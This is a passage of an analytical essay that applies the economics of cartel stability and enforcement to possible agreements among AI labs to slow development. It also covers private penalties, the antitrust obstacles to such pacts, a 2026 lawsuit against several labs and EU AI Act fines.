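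*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) uses a dice game to show why cheating takes time to detect. Suppose you expect to lose 15 of 50 rounds but lose 20. With a fair die, you would lose at least that many about 8 percent of the time, so you might put it down to luck. You would lose 40 or more rounds in 100 only about 2 percent of the time, and 400 or more in 1,000 practically never. The loss rate is 40 percent in all three games, but only the longest gives you solid grounds for an accusation. A firm with noisy sales figures must likewise wait for more evidence, and the cheat keeps its gains in the meantime.

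Stigler thought a cartel could best prevent hidden discounts by fixing each member's share of the market. A firm's total sales are easier to check than the price on every invoice. He also expected cheating to be more tempting when customers are large, because a single secret discount could then win a big part of the market.

### When future profits outweigh the gain from cheating

Firms that meet year after year have something to lose by cheating. Suppose three identical firms share a yearly monopoly profit of 90, so each gets 30. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly the whole 90 for one year. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything from then on. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit a year from now. Keeping the agreement forever is worth

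30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30 / (1 − δ).

A firm keeps to the agreement if this is at least 90, which requires δ to be at least 2/3. For n firms and a yearly monopoly profit of Πᵐ, the condition is

(Πᵐ / n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ Πᵐ, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5 to sustain a cartel, and ten need at least 0.9, because extra members shrink each firm's profit from cooperating while the profit from cheating stays the same.

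Slow detection makes the condition stricter. If a cheat can take the whole 90 for k years before the others notice, δᵏ must be at least 1 − 1/n. With three firms, δ must be at least about 0.82 if detection takes two years and about 0.87 if it takes three.

### Price wars without a cheat

In that example, the firms eventually learn for certain that someone has cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled how a cartel could police itself when its members never learn this. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output, and weak demand can lower the price just as cheating can. The firms choose a trigger price in advance. If the market price falls below it, they all compete freely for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement.

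No firm cheats in this equilibrium, because cheating makes a price war more likely. Price wars still happen when demand is weak enough. The firms can work out that no one has cheated, but they have to fight the price war anyway, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished.

Suppose that a firm earns 30 a year under the agreement and 45 in a year when it cheats, and that δ is 0.9. The price falls below the trigger in 10 percent of years if everyone complies and in 50 percent if someone cheats. The table compares four possible price wars.

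| Price war after a low price | Expected cost of cheating | Deters a gain of 15? | Value of the agreement if all comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year at zero profit | 9.9 | No | 275 |
| Two years at zero profit | 17.5 | Yes | 256 |
| One year at a loss of 20 | 16.5 | Yes | 259 |
| Zero profit forever | 56.8 | Yes | 158 |

Without false alarms, the agreement would be worth 300. The threat of a permanent price war is nearly four times as large as needed to deter cheating, but it cuts the agreement's value by almost half, because a bad year will eventually trigger the war.

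One harsh year of punishment works slightly better here than two mild ones. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti studied the general problem in 1986 and found that the best punishments can be harsher than ordinary competition. Pearce later explained why in a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). A cartel does better to react severely to only the most suspicious prices, because reacting mildly to a wide range of them is a worse way to tell good behaviour from bad.

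Firms must also be willing to suffer the loss. Abreu's solution restarts the punishment if any firm refuses to take part. In the example, a firm that accepts the loss of 20 and then returns to the agreement can expect about 213 in total. If it sits out the price war, earns nothing that year and faces the same punishment a year later, it can expect about 192, so it takes part.

### The railways of the 1880s

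The Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways, became the standard test of these ideas. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to study the cartel's prices and quantities. He favoured an explanation in which the railways also switched between cooperating and competing, and rejected one based on changes in demand and costs alone.

Such switches fit Green and Porter's model, but they would also fit a cartel that kept collapsing because its members really cheated. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, therefore looked at what had set off the price wars and whether the railways had secretly cut prices. He found "some support" for Green and Porter's model.

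Rotemberg and Saloner cite the same railways to support a different theory, that the temptation to cheat is often greatest when demand is high, because a firm that cheats then gains a boom year's profits and later loses only the profits of ordinary years. *The JEC Revisited* attributes the railway cartel's breakdowns to debt, because a heavily indebted firm is less likely to keep to a cartel agreement. The express companies of the same period were all creditors, and their cartel never broke down. This comparison covers only two cartels, but data from a much larger sample, described below, support the same conclusion.

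### How the sugar refiners dealt with cheats

The railway studies infer firms' behavior from prices, while *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses a record of what cartel members told one another. Fourteen firms with nearly all the cane sugar refining capacity in the United States formed the Sugar Institute in December 1927. Louis Placé, a vice president at one member firm, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. The notes were very frank, and only about six colleagues saw them.

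The Institute adopted rules that made secret discounts easier to spot but, on its lawyers' advice, did not fix prices or market shares. For example, refiners had to report every sale of damaged sugar, because a refiner could favour a customer by invoicing good sugar as damaged. The Institute also sent out investigators and auditors. The gap between the prices of refined and raw sugar widened by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds compared with the three years before, so the arrangement worked at least in part. It also meant worse service for some customers. Large buyers in Buffalo preferred delivery by barge to rail, but the Institute refused because barge deliveries could hide discounts.

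Refiners cheated anyway. One gave a Detroit chain store a secret price concession, and another sold to a dummy company that fronted for a forbidden broker. In the models, suspected cheating sets off a price war, but the refiners investigated first. An accuser had to bring evidence to a meeting, and the accused could answer it. Investigators once produced an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale, but Placé examined it and decided that it only reflected the seller's bookkeeping, and all the refiners received notice of the mistake. When an accusation held up, the guilty firm usually stopped cheating and the others took no further action.

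If the cheating continued, or a firm broke a rule openly, the others typically matched it. When one refiner charged the cheaper barge rate for rail shipments, the others did the same but did not start a general price war. A firm that retaliated in secret without the others' approval risked being treated as a cheat itself. The refiners threatened broader retaliation only over large-scale cheating of several kinds in the South, where the refiner C&H threatened to ask for the whole code to be suspended in Texas.

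Genesove and Mullin point out that firms in Green and Porter's model punish even when nobody has cheated, in order to deter cheating, while the sugar refiners tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent. They partly attribute this mildness to the brokers who sold the sugar. Brokers earned a commission on every sale and often gave the discounts themselves, and a refiner could not easily tell them to follow the code one day and ignore it the next. The evidence covers one trade association over eighteen months and comes from one man's notes, but few other sources show so directly how firms reasoned about retaliation.

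### How long cartels last and what ends them

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, collected 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted of collusion since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted at least 7. In other large samples that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed in 2006, the averages range from 3.7 to 10 years. These figures may be too high for cartels in general, since prosecutors may never learn of a cartel that fails within months.

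Antitrust authorities ended 49 of the 81 cartels without a member coming forward voluntarily. Another 17 ended when a member confessed in return for amnesty. Seven collapsed mainly because producers outside the cartel grew, six collapsed mainly because of cheating, and two ended for unknown reasons. But six is too low a count of defections. A firm that has decided to leave has every reason to seek amnesty at the same time, so Levenstein and Suslow treat a confession as a form of exit.

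The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc shows how firms made that choice. It told the European Commission about its cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, but did not disclose another in methylglucamine. The methionine cartel had lost most of its effect on prices because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join. The two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the entire world market, and their cartel was still profitable.

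In other samples, cheating ranges from a minor to a leading cause of cartel breakdown, depending on what the researchers count. In the four international samples in the 2006 survey, cheating and internal disagreement together account for 24 to 59 percent of breakdowns. The survey also covers case studies of 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries, where cheating can be separated from disagreement. Cheating ended only three of these episodes, while new competitors ended just over a third and failed bargaining ended about a quarter.

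Levenstein and Suslow also estimated what affected the yearly risk that the 81 convicted cartels would break up for reasons other than an outside investigation. If one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, the risk was about 3.4 times as high, which fits the debt explanation for the railways. Cartels that retaliated against cheats had about four times the risk of those that did not. Almost all the cartels relied on the threat of retaliation, but only 19 percent are known to have carried it out.

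Members punish when an agreement is already in trouble, and the data record only whether a cartel ever punished anyone, not when, so the estimate doesn't show that punishment destroys cartels. It is also based on only 32 breakups. In a smaller sample that also accounts for industry concentration, it falls to about 2.5 and is no longer statistically significant.

The threat of punishment clearly mattered in at least one case. Dow Chemical had agreed to leave some regions to German bromine producers. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow for breaking the agreement, and Dow began selling in those regions.

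### Buying back the excess

A third of the 81 cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members whose sales fell short. In the citric acid cartel, which fixed prices from about July 1991 to June 1995, senior executives ("the masters") set the broad terms, and lower-level "sherpas" ran the cartel from day to day. The sherpas shared monthly sales figures and compared each firm's yearly total with its quota. A firm that had exceeded its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from a member that had fallen short.

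Suppose the acid sells for 10 a unit and costs 6 to make, and one firm sells 20 units more than its quota. It earns an extra 80. If it must then buy 20 units from a rival at 10 when it could have made them for 6, it loses 80 and the rival gains 80. The purchase cancels the profit from overselling, and nobody has to prove why the firm oversold. A firm that cheated owes the same as one whose customers unexpectedly ordered more, so the problem of false accusations largely disappears.

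In the vitamin A cartel, a member that ran ahead of its quota during the year had to slow its sales so that the others could catch up. It bought from them only if it was still well ahead at the end of the year.

Levenstein and Suslow estimate that cartels with such a scheme had about one-seventh of other cartels' risk of breaking up on their own. Some of that difference probably reflects trust. A buy-back works only if the firm that oversold cooperates, and members who trust each other enough to agree on one might have stayed together anyway.

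### The oil price war of 2020

When cartels did punish a member, the dispute was often as much about the terms of the agreement as about a breach. In the European cartel for pre-insulated heating pipes, the producer Løgstør refused terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader. Prices in major markets then fell by 20 percent, but the producers kept meeting.

Saudi Arabia and Russia had a similar dispute in March 2020. The pandemic was reducing demand for oil, and Russia refused to join a deeper production cut by OPEC+, an alliance of oil-exporting states. Saudi Arabia responded within days by offering discounts and announcing that it would pump more. The price of crude fell by about a quarter on 9 March alone. On 12 April, the exporters agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, far more than the cut Russia had rejected in March.

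Saudi Arabia had openly carried out an expensive threat, and the two countries were cooperating again within weeks. It is hard to know how much the price war changed Russia's mind, because demand collapsed in those same weeks and the US government pressed both sides to settle. Levenstein and Suslow leave OPEC out of their work because governments, unlike firms, care about economic stability and political influence as well as profit.

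### What carries over to AI labs

Oil prices recovered after the price war, but a lab's head start can outlast its rivals' retaliation, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The three-firm example can show how much this matters. Suppose the cheat goes on earning c a year after the others retaliate, because they cannot erase its lead. It then keeps to the agreement only if

30 / (1 − δ) ≥ 90 + cδ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 60 / (90 − c).

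If c is 0, the firm needs a δ of at least 0.67, as before. If c is 20, it needs at least 0.86. Once c reaches 30, which is what the firm earned by cooperating, no amount of patience is enough to keep it in the cartel.

The AI race also resembles a market with one very large customer, where Stigler expected the most cheating. Levenstein and Suslow found no significant sign that large customers destabilise cartels, but only about 6 percent of the cartels in their sample sold to highly concentrated industries, which is too few to offer the labs much reassurance.

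Retaliation would also hurt a lab more than it hurts a cartel member. A firm in a price war loses profit for a while, and its customers benefit from the low prices. A lab that resumes racing adds to a danger it shares with the defector and everyone else. It might therefore hesitate to retaliate, and the defector could count on that. Abreu's harsher punishments would make this problem worse, because the most intense race is also the most dangerous, and after a catastrophe there may be no agreement to return to.

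Labs could borrow more from the sugar refiners and the citric acid producers. If one lab used more computing power than the agreement allowed, the others could hear its explanation and then either take the same extra allowance or cut that lab's allowance for the next quarter. Matching the overrun would loosen the limits a little each time, while cutting the allowance would keep them in place. But a cut would require the lab's cooperation, and the lab could not give back what its researchers had learned. Both methods suit small overruns far better than a secret attempt to take the lead.

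Neither method works on a lab that never joined. Chinese producers outside the vitamin B6 cartel raised their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel gave up. A pact among American labs could fail the same way even if every member kept its word.

Small members might also be more dangerous in AI than in chemicals. Havell's doctoral thesis finds that small firms in large cartels join and leave most often. Cartels with more of this turnover were less likely to break down. But a small chemical producer usually stays small after leaving, while a small lab might overtake everyone. If the lab is also short of money, it may care as little about profits several years away as an indebted railway did.

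The small number of labs is more encouraging. In the basic condition, five labs would need a δ of 0.8, compared with 0.95 for twenty. This advantage may be slight in practice, since Levenstein and Suslow found that the number of members made no clear difference to how long cartels survived. They report that earlier comparisons found the same.

A bigger advantage is that labs could openly invite inspection, if the law allowed their agreement. Cartels also wanted outside checks but had to keep them secret. Members of the pipe cartel had their auditors certify each firm's yearly sales and then swapped the certificates. A Swiss company called Fides collected production and sales reports from Europe's cartonboard makers and sent back the totals. Evaluators working inside the labs could see much more than sales figures, and staff could report what the evaluators missed. Whistleblowers set off the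 investigations of the cartels in citric acid and lysine, a feed additive.

Levenstein and Suslow found no significant effect of monitoring on survival, but members monitored one another in about 80 percent of the cartels they studied, and the rest may have had less need to. The case studies suggest that successful cartels preferred to invest in monitoring because price wars cost them so much. Labs have an even stronger reason to invest in it, because if evaluators notice an overrun in its first weeks, the other labs can still match it or deduct it from the next allowance.

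## Could the labs punish a leaver themselves without breaking the law?

A lab can always legally respond to a rival's defection by speeding up again. But that restarts the race, so members of an agreement would rather have a penalty that hurts only the defector. Companies in other industries have used deposits, agreed damages, exclusion from shared benefits and loss of insurance. Members would have to settle the terms of any of these in advance, and competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast they develop their products.

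### Deposits and hostages

The simplest private penalty is a bond. Each lab deposits money with an escrow agent, a neutral party such as a bank. The agent returns the deposit when the agreement ends, or pays it out if an arbitrator finds that the lab broke the limits. The members set the amount, which has to be as large as a fine that would deter the same breach.

With a deposit, nobody has to recover money that a defector has already spent. Shavell's limit still applies, because a lab cannot deposit more than it can raise. Deposits also cost honest members money. If a lab's capital costs 15 percent a year and the escrow account earns 4 percent, a $10 billion deposit costs the lab $1.1 billion a year even if nobody ever cheats.

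The economist Oliver Williamson compared such deposits to the hostages that rulers once exchanged. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), he points out that a valuable hostage can tempt the holder to keep it, so the best hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the ugly one, because the other king will be less inclined to keep her.

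Cash is a poor hostage by this standard because labs that split forfeited deposits have a reason to accuse one another. The members could avoid this by sending the money to a charity or safety research fund that has no say in the verdict.

The labs could also use shares as a hostage, with a trustee holding part of each lab's stock and handing it over after a breach. In the two-lab example, a lab gets 5 by racing alone and 3 by keeping its word, so losing 40 percent of its shares would cancel the gain from racing. If half of all breaches went undetected, the trustee would need to hold 80 percent. Unlike a fixed sum, this penalty grows with the prize, but it may not grow enough. If the prize were 50, losing 40 percent would take away 20, well short of the 47 needed.

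Labs could also own parts of each other from the start, with no trigger. If the two labs each owned 40 percent of the other, a lab that raced alone would get 60 percent of its own 5 and 40 percent of its rival's 0, for a total of 3. That is the same as it gets by slowing down. Smaller stakes would deter racing less. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, without voting rights. In the example, a one-way stake of that size would reduce what the owner gains by racing alone from 2 to about 1.6.

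Stakes of 40 percent would bring the labs close to a merger. The Clayton Act, another American antitrust law, prohibits share purchases that may substantially reduce competition. Directors would also have to justify to shareholders why they had put so much of the company at risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such an agreement, lists directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks.

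### Why courts may refuse to enforce a penalty

Instead of depositing money, the labs could agree in advance on a sum, known as liquidated damages, that a defector would owe the other members. They would collect it after a court or arbitrator found a breach. Liquidated damages suit a pacing agreement in one respect, because a lab that fell behind its competitors would find it very hard to prove how much money that had cost it.

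American courts enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but generally refuse if its purpose is to punish. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that judges often follow, the part of a bond that exceeds the loss is similarly unenforceable. So a lab might recover part of its deposit even after an undisputed breach.

This rule causes trouble when detection is uncertain, because Becker's rule requires the fine to rise as detection gets worse, while the victim's loss stays the same. In the two-lab example, a lab that slows down while its rival races falls from 3 to 0, losing 3, while the defector gains only 2. Damages of 3 are therefore enough if at least two-thirds of breaches are detected. If only half are, damages have to be 4, and a court might treat the extra 1 as a penalty.

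The penalty rule also makes Williamson's problem harder to solve. Sending a forfeited deposit to charity gives rivals no reason to make false accusations, but it compensates nobody, so it looks more like a penalty.

Labs have some room to write contracts that avoid the rule. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, presumes that an agreed sum for breaching a commercial contract is valid unless the party challenging it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. English law is even more permissive. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), English courts have struck down a clause only if its burden is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in performance, and avoiding a catastrophe might well count as such an interest. The labs could also turn the penalty into a reward, with each lab paying into a common pool and getting part of its money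 back after every quarter in which it complied. A judge might still treat that arrangement as a penalty.

None of this helps if the agreement itself is unlawful. Courts generally do not enforce promises that break antitrust law, so a lab sued for damages would argue that the whole agreement was illegal. A deposit is somewhat safer, because courts often refuse to help either side of an illegal agreement, which favours whoever already has the money. But in *Perma Life Mufflers* (1968), the Supreme Court allowed participants in an allegedly unlawful scheme to sue over it.

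### Exclusion and insurance

The members could instead stop sharing information or resources with the defector. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists what labs might usefully share, including methods for aligning models, reports of accidents and near misses, and computing power for safety tests. The other members, or a joint body acting for them, could impose this penalty by a vote. Its size depends on how much they share. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, so a lab excluded from such an exercise would lose little.

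A bigger pool would make exclusion a harsher penalty, though perhaps not for the labs most likely to leave. A lab that thinks the danger is exaggerated values other people's safety research less. Withholding some kinds of information would also harm everyone else. If the members know how criminals are stealing model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and don't tell the defector, criminals could steal its most powerful system. Withholding shared computing power is better because it slows the defector down without weakening its security.

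An insurer could also cancel a lab's cover or raise its premium when the lab fails an audit or loses its membership. The cover may run to billions, but losing it would cost the lab much less than that, because a payout is unlikely and the lab would stop paying the premium. Suppose a lab has a 1 percent chance each year of having to pay $20 billion and buys full cover for $250 million a year. If the insurer cancels, the lab saves the premium and takes on an average yearly loss of $200 million. It is $50 million a year better off on average, and the only harm to it is that it now carries the risk itself.

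Losing insurance hurts much more when a company cannot operate without it. Investors, landlords, large customers or a government could require a lab to be insured.

### Nuclear plants and chemical makers

American nuclear operators take seriously the judgments of a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but discusses them with the industry's chief executives, so they know whose plant is rated the worst.

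The industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own, also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill described this arrangement in 2011, when it recommended INPO as a model for oil drilling. Federal rules require a plant to carry property insurance, so a utility could hardly ignore the insurer.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how far INPO's own influence went. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of the institute, INPO criticised the plant's management repeatedly over several years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the board of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, that its recovery plan was inadequate.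 The company's chairman and president left in 1988, and the plant restarted in 1989.

INPO's criticism had far more influence once the regulator had closed the plant and the company was losing money every day. INPO could identify bad management in detail, but it could not order a shutdown. Rees's title refers to another source of its influence, which was that each operator knew an accident at someone else's plant could put the whole industry out of business.

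The chemical industry created a similar programme without comparable pressure behind it. Its main American trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on safety and pollution, but in the programme's first decade the association did not send outside inspectors or expel members that fell short.

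King and Lenox (2000) measured the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using toxic emissions data from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that members improved faster than other chemical firms, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies with worse pollution records were more likely to take part, possibly because membership improved their image. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

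These studies don't isolate the effect of sanctions, since the two industries differ in many other ways. One difference that matters a great deal for AI is that most American utilities had a local monopoly in the 1980s, so a plant that closed for repairs did not lose its customers to another utility, while a lab that stops training can lose its customers and its lead. INPO also asked its members to run their plants safely, not to produce less electricity, which makes it a better legal model for shared safety tests than for a limit on the speed of AI development.

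### Why a pause can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output. As Felstead explains, labs that pause together are rivals agreeing to hold back their products, so a court might rule the pause illegal without considering how dangerous those products were.

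Even the rule of reason might not help the labs. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and the Court would not let the engineers argue that competition itself was the danger. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

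Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. Labs could also argue that common safety tests help competition by making customers more willing to trust and buy AI products. That argument is weaker for a limit on speed.

Penalties make the legal problem worse. A pause holds better if it has firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection. Felstead points out that these features also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A plaintiff who found a schedule of forfeited deposits would need little other evidence that the labs had made promises to each other.

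In 1936 the Supreme Court ruled against an institute that sugar refiners had set up in the 1920s. It objected less to the refiners' announcing their prices in advance than to the steps they took to make one another stick to them. In 1941 it ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose dressmakers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Guild had its own tribunal and fined members who broke its rules. The Court counted the tribunal and fines against the Guild and did not accept the fight against copying as an excuse.

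The Guild's refusal to supply was a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. Expelling a lab from a research pool could be one too. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the per se rule did not automatically apply to a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member. The rule might apply if a cooperative had market power or controlled something that firms needed to compete. Losing access to a research pool like that would hurt a defector most, so exclusion becomes legally riskier as it becomes a stronger deterrent.

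Labs that guess wrong about the law could face heavy penalties. Customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, state attorneys general can sue regardless of what the federal government decides, and executives can go to prison for serious violations.

### Which kind of pause is safest?

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, when one lab fails a safety test, the others pause similar work. Versions of the scheme differ in how tightly they bind the labs. In the table below, the middle column gives the penalties each version could support, and the right-hand column follows Felstead's assessment.

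| Version | What could happen to a defector | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself under public pressure | Criticism, and rivals resume work | Low, because the labs have agreed nothing |
| Each lab contracts separately with the same auditor | The auditor exposes it or claims damages under its contract | Medium |
| The labs sign a formal agreement | It loses a deposit, owes damages or faces expulsion | High, possibly illegal per se |

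In a fourth version, the law requires the pause. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a lab that pauses to obey the law is not conspiring with its rivals.

The shared auditor is the most interesting compromise, but it is still risky because one lab's failed test would limit what another lab could sell, even if the two had never signed anything together. Recent cases about pricing software raise a similar question. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a federal appeals court revived a suit in July against Atlantic City casino hotels that had allegedly given private data to the same pricing service, each knowing that its competitors did so too. In 2025, a different appeals court, which covers California, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. That may reassure the labs a little, but an auditor that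 could order a pause would have more control over its clients than software that recommends a room rate.

A lab's public promises can also create legal risk. In its charter, OpenAI pledges to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AI with general human abilities before OpenAI does. Felstead notes in his March article that a promise only to stop competing might count as a decision OpenAI made alone, but assistance would presumably require the rival's consent. Carrying out the pledge might therefore create an unlawful agreement.

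### The lawsuit against the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first pacing essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced what subscribers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes approving replies that rival executives posted on the day the essay was published, and a statement that senior employees of several labs signed in July. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

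The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together "that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This is almost word for word the argument from *Professional Engineers*. They don't object to a lab slowing down by itself.

The case looks weak on the facts. Rival executives publicly praised Amodei's essay, but that does not show they promised him they would slow down, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs have needed more than similar behaviour to make an agreement plausible. They must also show they were harmed. Legal 500 describes a ruling in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. The AI subscribers would similarly have to show they would have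 had better models without the agreement.

A signed pact with dates, limits and penalties would make both points much easier to prove. Even if the suit fails, it may therefore discourage the labs from adding penalties.

### The fight over an exemption

Felstead argues in a March article that uncertainty alone discourages useful cooperation, and quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Some senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, but the attempt already appeared to have stalled by the time she reported it in September.

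OpenAI was less interested in a waiver. Altman wrote that the company did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and he saw no need for a waiver just to talk. The two companies may not disagree about the law, because talking about safety is much less risky than agreeing on a pace.

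Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to the companies' motives because they were seeking both regulation, which could keep new competitors out, and permission to cooperate among themselves. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports a similar objection from Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who did not want a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules while protected by a waiver. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse.

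Three other current and former officials said existing law was good enough. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, argued that it already covers dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, offered to meet any lab with a concern and said he was considering an update to the government's 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity information. No lab had asked for a meeting by then, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

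These officials are probably right about threat reports and joint testing, which resemble the exchanges of technical information that the 2014 guidance allows. They have not shown that a lab could lawfully promise its rivals to train more slowly, let alone forfeit money for breaking the promise. Mondaq's article makes the same distinction and warns that coordination on release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation raises harder questions. Kanter also said that AI firms don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products, which, if true, would make a pacing agreement unnecessary. But his argument assumes that each lab can be careful even if its rivals aren't, and the labs want an agreement mainly because they think they can't.

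Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable too. Price-fixers have often claimed to be protecting the public, and an exemption wide enough to cover a slowdown could also cover a quiet deal to delay cheaper products. Congress could reduce that risk by writing a narrow exemption. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses for ventures that register with the government. The Act currently excludes agreements to restrict output, but his amendment would allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, for a limited time and subject to review.

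### What the labs could rely on in December 2026

No exemption is publicly known to have become law by early December. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which goes well beyond permission to discuss safety. The defence bill was still open at the start of December, but Lau and colleagues describe a push to use it for chip export controls, and Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January.

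Most antitrust specialists in a November survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption but thought that government guidance would help (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One of the unnamed respondents doubted that the agencies could even weigh safety against lost competition after the *Professional Engineers* ruling.

New guidance may come sooner than a law. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were working on a replacement by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. But on 5 August, less than a month after relaunching these letters, the department withdrew one from 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ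 Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A lab would want firmer protection before locking up billions of dollars for several years.

Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, though a judge might find it persuasive. White House approval does not make a pact lawful either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity without authority from Congress. The companies that signed the White House Accord face the same problem if their meetings about safety standards turn into a deal about speed. Even the waiver Amodei requested in September might not have covered a forfeited deposit or an expulsion, because he asked only for permission to talk.

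## Could a government fine a lab or withdraw its licence?

A government can penalise a lab without the antitrust risk that a private pact carries. By December 2026, the European Union and several American states had passed laws that let them fine frontier developers over safety. None of these laws limits how fast a lab may develop AI, so a lab that broke a pacing agreement could be fined under them only if it also broke a rule on, for example, testing, disclosure or security.

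### The fines on the books

The EU's AI Act allows the largest fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has held this power since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer for deliberately or negligently breaking the Act's rules for such models, and for withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a request to fix a problem. For the most capable models, the rules include reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise a fine.

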